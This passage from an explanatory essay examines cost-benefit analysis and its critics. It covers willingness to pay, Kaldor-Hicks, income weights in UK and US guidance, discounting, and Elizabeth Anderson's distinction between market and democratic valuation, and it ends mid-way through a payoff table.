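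Cohen didn't think that welfare was all that mattered either. He would give a wheelchair to a man who couldn't walk even if the man were cheerful without one. He proposed equal access to advantage, which includes both welfare and resources, though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what else it included or how to compare different people's advantages. He also answered Dworkin's argument about regret by suggesting that a fair share could be one that gives people equal opportunities for welfare.

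Choice is hard to separate from luck. Cohen noticed that Rawls had been reluctant to reward people for effort, because natural talent and good fortune influence how hard people try and we can't separate out their contribution. The same is surely true of tastes. A child may choose to take up the cello because her parents, whom she didn't choose, play it. Knight mentions that Cohen later came to think that even a taste someone has willingly developed can deserve support, because she may value the thing for good reasons and be unlucky only in its price. On that view, a council would have to judge whether the cello, or the claret, is worth valuing.

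Kaplow's *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (2020) notes that expensive tastes play a part in the theories of Dworkin, Rawls, Scanlon and Arneson. These writers disagree about whether to measure people's shares by resources, opportunities or something else, but none would let Louis enlarge his share just by wanting more.

### Willingness to pay

Officials who choose where to build a road have no units of welfare to add up, so they use money. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging public spending, describes social cost-benefit analysis as estimating each option's main costs and benefits in money. Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives the option's net value. Officials begin with market prices. A public park has no price, so they may look at how much more people pay for houses near green space, or at the time and money visitors spend travelling to the park. They can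 also ask people what they would be willing to pay, but the government regards surveys as less reliable and allows them only when good evidence from behaviour isn't available.

Most projects make somebody worse off, so they rarely satisfy the Pareto principle. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a more permissive test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. They don't have to pay the compensation. If they did pay it, the change would also satisfy the Pareto principle, because nobody would be worse off.

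Suppose the town needs a bypass. It can run past Charles's house or past a terrace of nine houses, one of them Bev's. Charles has an income of £200,000 a year, and Bev and each of her neighbours have £20,000. The traffic noise would reduce everyone's welfare by the same amount. Suppose also that an extra pound matters to a person in inverse proportion to her income, so it is worth ten times as much to Bev as to Charles. If Bev would pay up to £200 a year to avoid the noise, Charles would pay up to £2,000.

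Cost of the noise for Charles: £2,000

Cost of the noise for the terrace: 9 × £200 = £1,800

The council should therefore send the road past the terrace. Charles could give each of the nine households £200 and still be £200 better off than if the road had gone past his house, so the decision passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. He keeps the money, and nine households suffer the noise instead of one.

This result conflicts with the equal-weight claim. By assumption, the ten households dislike the noise equally, so their preferences should count equally, as they would if the council could measure welfare directly. A utilitarian who believes in satisfying preferences therefore has as much reason as anyone to object to adding up willingness to pay.

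Budgets also limit what people can offer, but they don't limit what people would accept in the same way. Suppose a tenant has £500 in savings, and a developer wants her flat for a project worth £5,000 to him. She can offer at most £500 to keep her home, but she might refuse to leave for less than £20,000. Neither can buy the other out, so she has to leave if the developer has the right to the flat, and she keeps her home if she has the right to stay. So the money test, like the bargain over the family's house, just supports whichever arrangement the law already had.

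### Distributional weights

A common remedy is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a weight that falls as income rises:

weight = (average income / own income)^η

η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 0, everyone's weight is 1, so a pound counts the same whoever has it. Analysts assume this when they use no weights. If η is 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra pound to her, as in the bypass example.

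Bev's weight: (40,000 / 20,000)^1 = 2

Charles's weight: (40,000 / 200,000)^1 = 0.2

Bev's £200 and Charles's £2,000 both become £400. The noise now costs each household the same, so nine households count for nine times as much as one, and the council should send the road past Charles.

Everything depends on η, and economists have to estimate it. A higher value also changes how we interpret the offers that people make.

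| η | Bev's weight | Charles's weight | Charles's offer if his loss equals Bev's £200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | £2,000 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.12 | about £4,000 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.11 | about £5,000 |

If η is 1.3 and Charles offers only £2,000, the noise bothers him about half as much as it bothers Bev. Analysts can't tell this from his offer alone. They also have to judge how much a pound matters to people with different incomes. Harsanyi thought we make such comparisons between people by imagining ourselves in their place.

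The weights also don't answer Scanlon's objection. If the monument builder earns £20,000, his offer for stone gets the same weight as his neighbour's offer for food. Weights correct for the size of people's budgets, so that money measures strength of preference more accurately, but they don't distinguish urgent from trivial uses of the money.

### Official practice in the United States and Britain

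In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulation for the White House, revised Circular A-4, its main guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of rules, to allow them to use income weights with an η of 1.4. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB applied the new version to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, then rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

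The weights had little time to affect anything. In *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), a former Food and Drug Administration official recalls working in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The official argues that many agencies could use weights and that the withdrawal hasn't weakened the case for doing so.

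Critics of the American weights think they lead to bad decisions. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) social welfare function* objects that the weights considerably penalise people with high incomes and could cause large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to losses of property. The article also warns of unequal protection against death. Economists usually value safety by asking what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Richer people can pay more, so every life would count equally only if the amounts people offered rose with income exactly as fast as their weights fell.

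The article's objection is that the evidence doesn't support such an exact match. Suppose that offers for safety rise in proportion to income. Charles then offers ten times as much as Bev, but with an η of 1.4 her weight is about 25 times his, so preventing his death counts only about 40 per cent as much as preventing hers. Without weights, it would count ten times as much. Most people would reject both results. An agency can avoid them by using one value for everybody, as American agencies normally do, but it then treats staying alive as equally urgent for everyone instead of valuing each person's safety by what that person would pay.

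Current UK government guidance uses weights. It sets η at 1.3, based on international evidence, and compares the affected group's median income with the national median, after adjusting for household size and make-up. Officials must show weighted and unweighted figures side by side. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed what it called a stronger steer towards looking at who gains and who loses.

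British officials also treat cost-benefit analysis as only part of a decision. The UK government tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its costs exceed its measured benefits, since it may have large benefits that nobody can put a price on. Ministers then have to weigh the figures against these other effects. So the objection that officials simply add up willingness to pay and follow the total doesn't describe the official procedure, although a precise total can easily have more influence than a paragraph about fairness.

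The UK government says in its guidance that a payment from one person to another doesn't in itself make society better or worse off, so it cancels out of the main calculation. But suppose the state takes £1,000 from Charles and gives it to Bev. With the official η of 1.3 and our average income of £40,000, Bev's weighted gain is about £2,460 and Charles's weighted loss is about £120, so society is better off by roughly £2,340. Officials have to report such effects in a separate distributional analysis, so they may give a minister one figure in which the transfer has no value and another in which it is very valuable.

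Using weights also requires information that officials often lack. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses modelling and data problems in the American approach. One general difficulty is that the person who first receives a benefit may not keep it. If a faster bus makes a poor district more attractive, the tenants' gain may go to their landlords, who have much lower weights, through higher rent. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) examines such spillovers between markets in a study of how to use weights for transport schemes.

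### Should governments leave distribution to taxes?

Many economists think that officials should add up unweighted costs and benefits, and that the government should help poor people through taxes and cash benefits instead. They needn't believe that a pound is worth the same to everyone. They argue that taxes and cash benefits help poor people at a lower cost.

Weighting costs and benefits by income can lead the government to choose an expensive way of helping people. Suppose a flood wall would cost taxpayers £200,000 and save £100,000 worth of property in Bev's street. With an η of 1.3, the benefit has a weight of 2.46 and counts as £246,000. If the taxpayers have average incomes, their costs have a weight of 1, so the wall passes. But if the government gave the street £150,000 in cash instead, the residents would be better off and the taxpayers would save £50,000.

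The opposite mistake is also possible. A wall that costs £20,000 and saves £100,000 worth of property in Charles's street would be rejected, because the benefit counts as only about £12,000. Yet everyone would gain if the government built the wall, taxed Charles and his neighbours £50,000 for it, and spent the remaining £30,000 on Bev's street.

Kaplow and Shavell made a general version of this argument about legal rules in 1994. High taxes on earnings can discourage people from earning more. A rule that favours people with low incomes has the same effect, since anyone who earns more loses some of its protection. So redistributing through rules discourages earning, as a tax does, and also distorts the rules. If the government used efficient rules and adjusted taxes to leave the distribution unchanged, there would be more for everybody.

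This argument is sound if the government does adjust taxes. The official who plans the bypass can't do that, and a benefit increase that Parliament could have made but didn't does nothing for the nine households losing sleep. Hicks hoped that over many projects most people would win more often than they lost, which would make compensation unnecessary. That might be true if gains and losses fell at random. But if planners use unweighted willingness to pay every time, the noise will keep going to people like Bev. Taxes are also poorly suited to compensating people who live beside a particular road, because they depend mostly on income and not on where people live.

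The argument also assumes that money can make up for whatever people lose. It usually can for property. But in 1970 the economist James Tobin observed that many people who tolerate large differences in income object to inequality in particular things, such as medical care or the vote. He called this specific egalitarianism. It is puzzling if the aim is to satisfy preferences, since a poor person might prefer cash to an operation. It makes more sense if other people's obligations to her depend on how urgent her need is. Elizabeth Anderson's objection to cost-benefit analysis is more basic. She argues that private willingness to pay is the wrong way to value some public goods, however we weight it.

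### People and animals who cannot bid

Distributional weights help people with little money, but not people who can't make any offer, because zero multiplied by 2.46 is still zero. Analysts have to use a substitute for the missing offer, and each substitute has its own problems.

To value protecting children, officials can ask what parents would pay. The answer depends on how much the parents love the child and how much money they have, so protecting Charles's daughter from traffic fumes would seem more valuable than protecting Bev's. A child whose parents don't care would get very little protection. Officials can instead count the child's health directly, using a measure such as the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life adjusted for how healthy it is. The UK government bases the monetary value of such a year on surveys of what people say they would pay for better health. If officials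 apply the same value to every child, it no longer depends on how rich a child's parents are or how much they care about her, though adults' preferences still set it.

People who will live a century from now have no bank balance either, and analysts give their benefits a smaller weight by discounting. The UK government's standard rate is 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. A benefit worth £1,000 in year 100 therefore counts as about £51 today:

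1,000 / (1.035^30 × 1.03^45 × 1.025^25) ≈ 51

For effects on life and health, the discount rate is 1.5 per cent in every year, so £1,000 worth of health in year 100 counts as about £226. Officials often don't look that far ahead. They normally assess regulations over 10 years and roads over 60, and agree longer periods with the Treasury for projects such as nuclear waste stores.

Part of the standard rate has the same justification as the distributional weights. If future people are richer than we are, an extra pound will matter less to them, just as it matters less to Charles. An extra year of healthy life won't matter less, which is why the government uses the lower rate for health. This reasoning depends on continued growth. If a project protects people who will be poorer than we are, perhaps because of the disaster it is meant to prevent, their gains should count for more than ours.

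The remaining 1.5 per cent is harder to defend. It partly allows for the risk that a catastrophe will prevent the benefits from arriving, which is a good reason to expect less from a project. It also reflects impatience. The government explains discounting by saying that people generally prefer benefits sooner and costs later. When Ana would rather have a holiday this year than next, she is choosing between two times in her own life. Her impatience gives her no obvious reason to care less about a stranger who will be born in 2090. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is ethically indefensible.

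The Treasury has commissioned an independent review of these rates, the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). Freeman and Groom had to consider, among other questions, whether the falling long-term rates are justified and whether the existing guidance on transfers of wealth between generations is still appropriate. The Treasury can decide whether to adopt their recommendations.

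The calculation usually values animals by what people would pay for them. If residents would pay £5,000 to keep the hedgehogs in the park, the analyst can record £5,000, but that measures how much people like hedgehogs. Rats may suffer just as much, and nobody would pay to keep them. The UK government also lets officials report effects in numbers other than money, such as the number of species harmed. That count can help to protect rare animals, but it would not change if the bypass injured 1,000 hedgehogs and left plenty elsewhere. The government defines social value as value to UK residents, so an animal's pain has no clear place in the calculation unless some resident cares about it.

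A defender of the preference standard could answer that we should estimate what children, future people and animals would prefer, and count that. This is reasonable for a hedgehog, which plainly prefers not to be run over. It is less helpful for future people, because our decisions will affect what they want. If the council turns the park into a car park, children born afterwards may grow up without missing the park. They might be just as satisfied as children who had one, because their preferences would have formed around the car park. To decide whether they had lost anything, the council would need a view about what is important in a childhood, and it couldn't get that view from the children's preferences.

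## How does Elizabeth Anderson separate market from democratic valuation?

The council has to give reasons to say what a park is worth to children who would never miss it. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that citizens should value parks this way, by reasoning about them together, and that customers properly value most things in shops differently. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), she proposed a theory of how economic goods differ from other goods, which she developed in her book *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993).

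"Market valuation" and "democratic valuation" are shorthand for a contrast Anderson draws in other terms. She writes of market norms, which suit economic goods or commodities, and of political goods, which she thinks people can secure only through democratic provision. A public body can follow market norms, as a council does when it auctions parking permits, so her contrast isn't the same as the one between private and public ownership.

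### Different ways of valuing

Anderson starts from what people do when they value something. Piper (1996) explains in *Making Sense of Value* that, for Anderson, to value a person or thing for itself is to have a set of favourable attitudes towards it, such as interest, awe or concern. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what a person should notice, feel, want and do. For example, parents who were proud of their daughter's exam results but only mildly sorry when she was in danger wouldn't love her, however strong their pride.

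A University at Buffalo reading guide lists six of Anderson's ways of valuing: use, respect, aesthetic admiration, friendly appreciation, romantic intimacy and loving commitment. To use a thing is to treat it as a means to one's own ends, so it makes sense to swap it for anything that serves those ends equally well. Ana loses nothing by replacing her kettle with a better one, but if she replaced her friends on the same principle, she would show that she had never valued them as friends. Goods therefore differ in how people should value them as well as in how much.

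On Anderson's theory, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it. One of her examples is an ugly bracelet that a woman cherishes because a friend gave it to her. If the two become enemies, it makes sense for the woman to stop cherishing the bracelet, even though its appearance and price haven't changed. An economist could record that she ranked it above £50 in March and below £5 in June. But to judge whether the change was reasonable, he would also need to know about the friendship.

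Anderson also thinks most states of affairs are worth caring about only because the people, animals, communities and things involved in them are worth caring about. A satisfied preference is a state of affairs. On this view, if the council cares about satisfying Ana's preferences, it should do so because it cares about Ana, and caring about her may require more than giving her what she prefers.

Some ways of valuing make deeper demands on us than others, and Anderson calls the goods that merit them higher goods. People may still sometimes give up some of a higher good for money. Qizilbash quotes her example of someone who moves to a distant city for a better-paid job and so sees less of a friend. Usually the friend has no reason to take offence. But it would be a betrayal to accept money from a third person on condition that she see the friend less often. She could gain the same £5,000 and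 lose the same 20 evenings in both cases, but only in the second does she treat the friendship as something she can sell.

Anderson says a practice degrades something when it expresses a lower valuation than the thing merits. Her example is slavery, which treats people as commodities. People can also make the opposite mistake by giving consumer goods a devotion that belongs in their relationships.

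Anderson argues that we find out which valuations make sense by exchanging reasons, trying to reach a point of view from which we can understand and endorse one another's attitudes. Piper notices that Anderson uses "makes sense" in two ways, sometimes meaning that we can understand an attitude and sometimes that there is good reason to have it. We may understand why 350 residents despise a minority family, perhaps because their parents did, and still find no good reason for their contempt. Anderson's explicit definition requires endorsement, so those residents can't defend their attitude just by explaining where it came from.

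Anderson also claims that people can value things in a particular way only where there are shared norms for expressing it. For example, nobody can honour a guest in a society where no gesture or words count as an honour. Piper thinks this is too strong, because it would mean that people who are too shy or awkward to express their affection don't have any. She adds that if nobody could value things without existing norms, it would be hard to see how anyone invented new ones. These are good objections, but Anderson's political argument depends only on the weaker claim that some ways of valuing are hard to sustain without suitable institutions. It would be hard, for instance, to go on treating strangers as fellow citizens in a town with nowhere to meet them.

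### An argument from freedom

In the 1993 version of *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, a chapter of her book, Anderson argues that a liberal who cares about freedom and autonomy, and who recognises that there are many kinds of value, should accept stricter limits on markets than liberals usually have. She argues from freedom, the value that defenders of markets most often appeal to, rather than claiming that the law should protect parks because they are nobler than car parks. Many people would disagree with that claim, and they might reasonably resent a government that ranked their pleasures for them.

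Anderson defines freedom as access to a wide range of significant options through which people can express their different valuations, and autonomy as confident self-government, according to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout. Putting more things up for sale can therefore reduce freedom if it makes them harder to value in other ways.

Medicine is one of Anderson's examples. A doctor who follows professional norms asks what a patient needs. A company that employs doctors for profit can press them to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay and to give worse care to those who can't. Patients could still buy plenty of treatments, but they would find it harder to get a doctor whose advice they could trust.

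Whether this happens in a particular trade is partly a question of fact. Students in a Pomona College seminar raised this point about Anderson's claim that tolerating prostitution changes how people regard women's sexuality even outside prostitution. According to the class notes, a ban might make some people freer and others less free, in which case a government couldn't decide what to do on the basis of freedom alone.

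### The five market norms

Anderson defines market goods as things that are properly produced, distributed and enjoyed under five norms. Political goods, in her view, must be open to everyone and provided according to principles and needs, and people must control them mainly by speaking up. Her ideal of fraternity between citizens contrasts with the first two market norms.

| Market norm | In Cleo's bakery | Norm for political goods |
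|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Cleo serves any stranger who can pay | Citizens treat one another as members of one community |
| Egoistic | Cleo and her customer each look after their own interests | Citizens forgo some claims that would be met at the expense of people worse off |
| Exclusive | Whoever buys the loaf decides who eats it | People have access whether or not they have paid |
| Want-regarding | Cleo sells to anyone with the money, whatever the reason | Citizens distribute the good by shared principles and needs |
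| Oriented to exit | Unhappy customers go elsewhere | Unhappy citizens speak up and take part in the decision |

Impersonal dealings have advantages, and Anderson doesn't want to abolish them. Ben can buy bread from Cleo even if she can't stand him. Once he has paid, he owes her nothing and needn't take an interest in her plans or health. In a village where people depended on favours, he would have to stay on good terms with the baker.

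Under the egoistic norm, each party to a sale may pursue his or her own aims and leave the other to do the same. Those aims need not be selfish. Cleo, for example, may give her whole income to a hospice. In the bypass case, Charles could easily outbid a terrace of poorer households to keep the road away from his house, and as a customer he would have no reason not to. But fraternity requires him, as a fellow citizen, to ask whether he can fairly expect nine other households to put up with the noise for his sake, and to regard living with them on fair terms as part of his own good.

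Exclusive goods suit market exchange because the buyer gets the benefit and can keep others from it. Few people would pay for a loaf that anyone could eat. But Bev's right to use the library doesn't become more valuable to her when the library turns her neighbour away. If the town wants the library to express that its residents are equals, admitting only those who had paid would defeat that purpose.

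The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If Ben dislikes Cleo's new rye bread, he can exit by no longer buying it, without explaining why. This is quick and needs nobody's agreement, but Cleo learns only that she sold fewer loaves. Ben could use his voice and tell her that the crust is too hard, but she has no duty to listen or to give him a vote on the recipe. A citizen who objects to the council's plans, however, is entitled to a say in them. If she loses the vote, she usually goes on living with the people who outvoted her.

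### Wants without reasons

The political philosopher Brian Barry used the term "want-regarding" in the 1960s for principles that take people's wants as given. Anderson calls markets want-regarding, meaning that sellers respond to wants backed by money and don't need to know the reasons for them. Suppose Cleo has one loaf left and three customers who would each pay £3 for it. The first has a hungry child at home, the second wants to feed the ducks, and the third is boycotting the supermarket because of how it treats its staff. To Cleo, as a seller, these are three equal offers, and if the second customer raises his to £4, he gets the loaf.

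Anderson concludes that market exchange doesn't distinguish urgent needs from intense desires, so the hungry child has no advantage over the ducks. Scanlon makes the same complaint about his monument builder, and Anderson's 1990 article lists his essay in its references. She also concludes that market exchange doesn't distinguish a considered principle from a taste. The third customer could explain why she thinks the supermarket is wrong, and other people could test her explanation, but the till records her purchase just as it would if she merely liked the crust.

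It is mostly a good thing that customers can buy what they like without having to justify their diets, hobbies or religion to a stranger. An unpopular group, for example, can buy paper and print its leaflets. Anderson regards this as a real freedom, and the argument against want-regarding distribution would be much weaker if it implied that shopkeepers ought to question customers about their reasons.

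But some goods exist to meet particular needs. Suppose the town has five parking spaces beside the health centre. If it rents them to the highest bidders, five people who like a short walk to the shops may get them. If it reserves them for patients who can't walk far, somebody has to ask drivers why they want a space and decide whether their reasons qualify. Drivers who are refused a space can challenge the rule, perhaps by arguing that it overlooks parents with very sick children. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on how much the parents would pay.

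People bring principles into markets through boycotts and fair-trade labels. They still influence sellers mainly by withholding money, so a customer with £20 to spend has twice the influence of an equally principled one with £10. If people organise a campaign and explain what they object to, they are using voice as well. Anderson's distinction between market and democratic norms is useful here because one person can follow both.

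A procedure can be want-regarding even when no money changes hands, as the council's original survey of the park was. A referendum can be want-regarding if people vote for whatever they happen to want and nobody discusses the choice. So Anderson's objection applies to the preference standard in general.

Anderson thinks that welfare economics encourages the spread of market norms because it ties welfare and freedom to people's given preferences instead of their rational attitudes. Qizilbash replies that informed preferences express rational attitudes, and that standard welfare economics takes the list of commodities as given without specifying what ought to be on it. He thinks her argument is stronger against economists such as Gary Becker, who analysed children as if they were durable consumer goods. This is a fair defence of the theory, but in practice an analyst who prices a park has put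 it on the list. Even a fully informed ranking shows only the result of a person's reasoning, so other people can't examine the reasoning or learn from it.

### Roads, parks and schools

Anderson's political examples are goods that many towns already provide publicly. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard proposed selling the streets to private owners, who would want to keep them safe and clean to attract customers. Suppose Ana has to walk along six streets to visit a friend, each with a different owner. Any owner could refuse to let her through, or let her through only if she carried no political leaflets. Even if she got there every day for a few pence, her freedom to see her friend would depend on six people's permission, which she wouldn't need on public roads.

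The seminar notes from Pomona College point out that public roads also reduce freedom, because governments force people to pay for them through taxes. Anderson has to say that the freedom to move around without permission outweighs this loss. That is plausible for main streets, but less so for a lane that serves three houses. A government could also allow private ownership and guarantee a right of way. This would preserve most of what she values, but only because owners would lose their ordinary right to keep people out.

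Suppose a company leases the town's park, plants more trees and charges £2 a visit. Enough people pay to make it profitable, and the visitors are delighted. But someone with no money to spare can't sit there, and the woman who scattered her parent's ashes under the lime trees needs a ticket to visit them. Visitors meet only other paying customers. In a public park, residents of all sorts share a place that belongs equally to each of them, and Anderson regards such contact as part of what makes people fellow citizens.

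The class notes question Anderson's argument because their author would rather watch people in a clean, safe shopping mall than in a dirty, dangerous park. Nobody gains much from an equal right to use a park that frightens them, so Anderson's argument depends on the council looking after the park. Residents can demand this through voice, but those with the most influence may be the first to leave for the mall, and the council then hears fewer complaints.

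In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman proposed giving parents vouchers that they could spend at a school of their choice. Unhappy parents could then move their child to another school, which he thought more direct than working through cumbersome political channels. Albert Hirschman found it revealing that Friedman considered leaving the direct way to express a view. Hirschman thought democratic politics consists of building and slowly improving such channels. He also warned that the parents who care most about quality tend to leave first, so a failing school loses the people most likely to improve it.

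Anderson thinks voice should govern schools because they train future citizens. A parent buying shoes for a child can reasonably consider just the child's comfort and the family budget. Choosing a school also affects other people's children, who will one day share a government with that child. If every family picks a school that teaches only what the family believes, the children may get little practice in arguing with people who disagree. This doesn't settle how much choice parents should have. According to the class notes, local control of schools often comes with unequal funding, and richer parents already use exit when they buy houses near the schools they like.

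### Sagoff's consumer and citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff had already contrasted consumers with citizens in discussing the environment. *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) describes a conference in Lewiston, a well-to-do town near Buffalo, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb programme. Parents said they were terrified because local children had developed leukaemia. Officials and company representatives called the fears ungrounded and compared the risk with that of smoking.

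The comparison might measure the danger accurately. But unlike smokers, who light their own cigarettes, the parents hadn't created the risk. They wanted to know who was responsible for the buried waste and what the town's children were owed, and a correct estimate of the risk would have only partly answered those questions.

Sagoff also describes apparent contradictions in his own behaviour. He loves his car and hates the bus, but votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport. He buys drinks in disposable bottles, but urges his state senator to ban the bottles. As a consumer he pursues what he wants for himself, while as a citizen he judges what the community should do and expects other people to agree or explain why they don't.

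In *The Economy of the Earth* (2007), Sagoff describes a class he taught about Mineral King, a mountain valley in California where the Disney company planned a ski resort. The state proposed a 20-mile highway to it, running partly through Sequoia National Park. Sagoff asked who had visited the valley or would visit it as long as it stayed undeveloped, and about six students raised their hands. The others mentioned mosquitoes and the lack of films. Many more liked the idea of a resort. Yet when he asked whether the government had been right to approve the resort, almost all the students said no.

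The students had answered two different questions, whether they would enjoy the resort and whether the government should allow it. An economist might suspect that they didn't know their own minds, but the second question calls for a judgement, and someone can judge that the government should not allow the resort while admitting she would have enjoyed the skiing. An analyst who records what each student would pay for a ski pass learns about the first question and may wrongly treat it as an answer to the second.

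Sagoff calls this kind of confusion a category mistake. In *Environmental Economics*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, he notes that people ordinarily explain their choices by their reasons, principles, promises and much else. In everyday speech a preference is an inclination, not a principled reason for a decision, but a total preference in the economists' sense can reflect either. This broad definition is harmless for describing what someone would choose, but it becomes a problem when the analyst treats everything it covers as a private benefit.

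Anderson accepts much of Sagoff's contrast between two kinds of judgement that one person can make, and builds it into a wider theory that includes the institutions in which people make them. Customers in a shop have a good way to express what they want to use, but no way to settle with others what they ought to protect. The same person might therefore behave differently in a shop and at a council meeting without being a hypocrite. Experiments have since tested how often people's behaviour differs in this way.

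### Pricing lives and landscapes

Anderson (1993) applies these ideas to official policy in her book's chapter *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*. She argues that human life and the environment should not be treated as mere commodities, and that analysts who value them only as commodities ignore their place in public life. She objects to giving such goods a money value based on what people accept or pay in markets.

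For risks to life, economists have often used wages. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that unpleasant or dangerous jobs should pay more. Suppose roofers earn £900 a year more than people in otherwise similar jobs on the ground, and their extra chance of dying at work is 3 in 10,000 a year. Dividing one by the other gives the value of a statistical life:

£900 / 0.0003 = £3,000,000

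The £3 million figure is a sum of payments for many small risks, like the values economists get by asking what people would pay for safety. An official may then use it as the benefit of preventing one death somewhere else, and reject a safety wall around a chemical store that would cost £4 million and prevent one death.

Defenders say that this method respects people's autonomy, because the figure comes from workers' own choices and not from an official's opinion of what their lives are worth. Anderson's case against it can be set out in steps:

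1. The method treats a worker's decision to take a dangerous job as a statement of how much he values his safety.
2. The decision may express something else. A roofer with two children may take the job because he feels responsible for supporting them, and he may value his life highly for the same reason.
3. His options depend on what employers offer. He can take the job or leave it, but he usually can't ask for the same job with a better harness and slightly lower pay.
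4. He may therefore accept the job without thinking that the risk is justified.
5. Officials then apply the resulting figure to people in quite different situations, such as residents beside a chemical store who never took a job there and get no extra pay.
6. So the figure doesn't report what either group would judge to be a reasonable risk, and using it doesn't respect their autonomy.

The fourth step concerns an ambiguity in the word "acceptable", which the University of Wisconsin's *Discussion Questions on "Values, Risks and Market Norms"* point out in an earlier article of Anderson's. A risk can be acceptable in the sense that somebody took it given the alternatives, or in the sense that it is fair to ask somebody to take it. The wage figures are evidence only that risks are acceptable in the first sense. Vasanti accepted her marriage in that sense when she thought she would otherwise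 have to beg.

In the same article, Anderson says that market mechanisms are "insensitive to many ethical distinctions" that people rightly draw between risks. A mountaineer chooses her own route and can turn back, while a roofer may have to work in high wind because his manager wants to finish by Friday. Even if their chances of death are equal, only the roofer has reason to complain that someone else is risking his life. When analysts reduce both cases to a probability and a price, they leave out who controls the risk and who profits from it.

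Economists can estimate more accurately what people will pay to avoid different kinds of risk if they adjust for workers' incomes or value each kind separately. Anderson's main objection would remain, because she doesn't think we can tell from a more accurate price whether the manager is entitled to send the roofer up in the wind.

There is also a factual dispute about whether workers receive the premium. In *Risk without reward* (2023), Dorman and Boden call wage compensation for hazardous work a myth, in response to economists and legal theorists who argue that workplaces need little safety regulation because higher wages already compensate workers fully for the danger. If Dorman and Boden are right, the £900 in our example may be far too high, or there may be no premium at all. Anderson's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because even a roofer who receives the full premium has only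 agreed to a job, and hasn't set a price at which other people may expose him or his neighbours to danger.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can make a better argument from the veil of ignorance. Suppose the government can spend £10 million either on road barriers expected to prevent ten deaths or on safer machinery expected to prevent two. People who didn't know whether they would be drivers or machine operators would have a better chance of surviving if the government built the barriers. Defenders can therefore argue that officials should use one value for every life and save as many as they can.

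Anderson's distinctions give a partial answer. If the machines are dangerous because their owner removed the guards, he should replace the guards, and the government needn't choose between his employees and the drivers. But sometimes the money must come from one budget. Whoever then chooses the machinery has to justify eight additional deaths, and can't do so just by saying that there are many kinds of value. Under her theory, citizens may choose the barriers; she denies only that a price on each life obliges them to.

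Analysts value landscapes in a similar way. Suppose residents make 5,000 visits a year to the park and spend an average of £4 on each, counting time and travel. The analyst might record at least £20,000 of benefit. If a car park would bring in £30,000, the park seems to be the worse use of the land. The calculation treats a visit like a cinema ticket, which people buy for their own enjoyment. It leaves out whether the lime trees deserve admiration and whether the town owes its poorer residents somewhere to sit.

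The analyst could ask people what they would pay to protect the park even if they never went there. Suppose the resident who spoke at the council meeting says £15. She had argued that a town should have one place where people can sit without buying anything. If her argument is good, it gives every councillor a reason to keep the park. Whether it is good doesn't depend on whether she can afford only £5 or offers £500. Adding her £15 to the total would treat her as a customer with a preference to satisfy, without considering whether her argument is right.

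### Democratic provision

Anderson's alternative is to let the people affected decide together, in institutions that give them a voice. In dangerous work, for example, workers should know the hazards and help set the safety rules, rather than merely choose whether to apply for the job. Suppose 40 roofers discover that better harnesses would cost each of them £200 a year in pay. They can discuss whether the harnesses work, whether the employer should bear the cost and whether tight deadlines are the real problem, before voting on whether to have the harnesses or keep the money.

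We would learn more about the roofers' judgement from either decision than from the original wages, because they would have compared options that no employer had offered them and had to answer one another's objections. A young roofer who didn't mind the risk might learn that an older colleague's knees made falls more likely. In the labour market he could have accepted the £900 without hearing about this.

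On environmental questions, citizens would discuss what they value about a place and what they owe to one another and to people who will live there later. They would still need experts to tell them, for example, how many deaths a safety wall would prevent and what else £4 million would buy. Anderson objects to letting a sum of private prices settle the question. Citizens can decide that a wall is too expensive without first agreeing on the price of a life.

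These institutions have to meet her norms for political goods. If the council met at two o'clock on a working day, or charged £10 for a seat, it would exclude people who had as much right to speak as those who attended. If the members traded favours and then announced a result, they would have voted without exchanging reasons. Public discussion can also favour people who are confident and have free evenings. This is a problem for her view, and institutions can reduce it but probably not remove it.

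The five norms also explain how Anderson's proposal differs from consulting the public. A council that sends out 1,000 forms and adds up the answers lets people state their preferences without having to consider anyone else's reasons, even if it calls the result democratic. Anderson wants people to be able to change the options as well as rank them. At a meeting, Cleo could suggest something that wasn't on the form and might satisfy almost everyone, such as moving the market stalls so that drivers could park behind the church.

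### "What should we do?"

In her 2001 paper on Sen, Anderson looks more closely at the reasons people have when they act together. Economists had found it hard to explain how what Sen calls commitment could be rational. Anderson explains that people can ask "What should we do?" as well as "What should I do, given what I want?"

Suppose Ana and Ben have neighbouring vegetable plots and share a well during a drought. If both use as much water as they like, the well runs low and both lose part of their crop. The first number in each pair is Ana's utility, and the second is Ben's.

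| | Ben saves water | Ben uses it freely |
|---|---|---|
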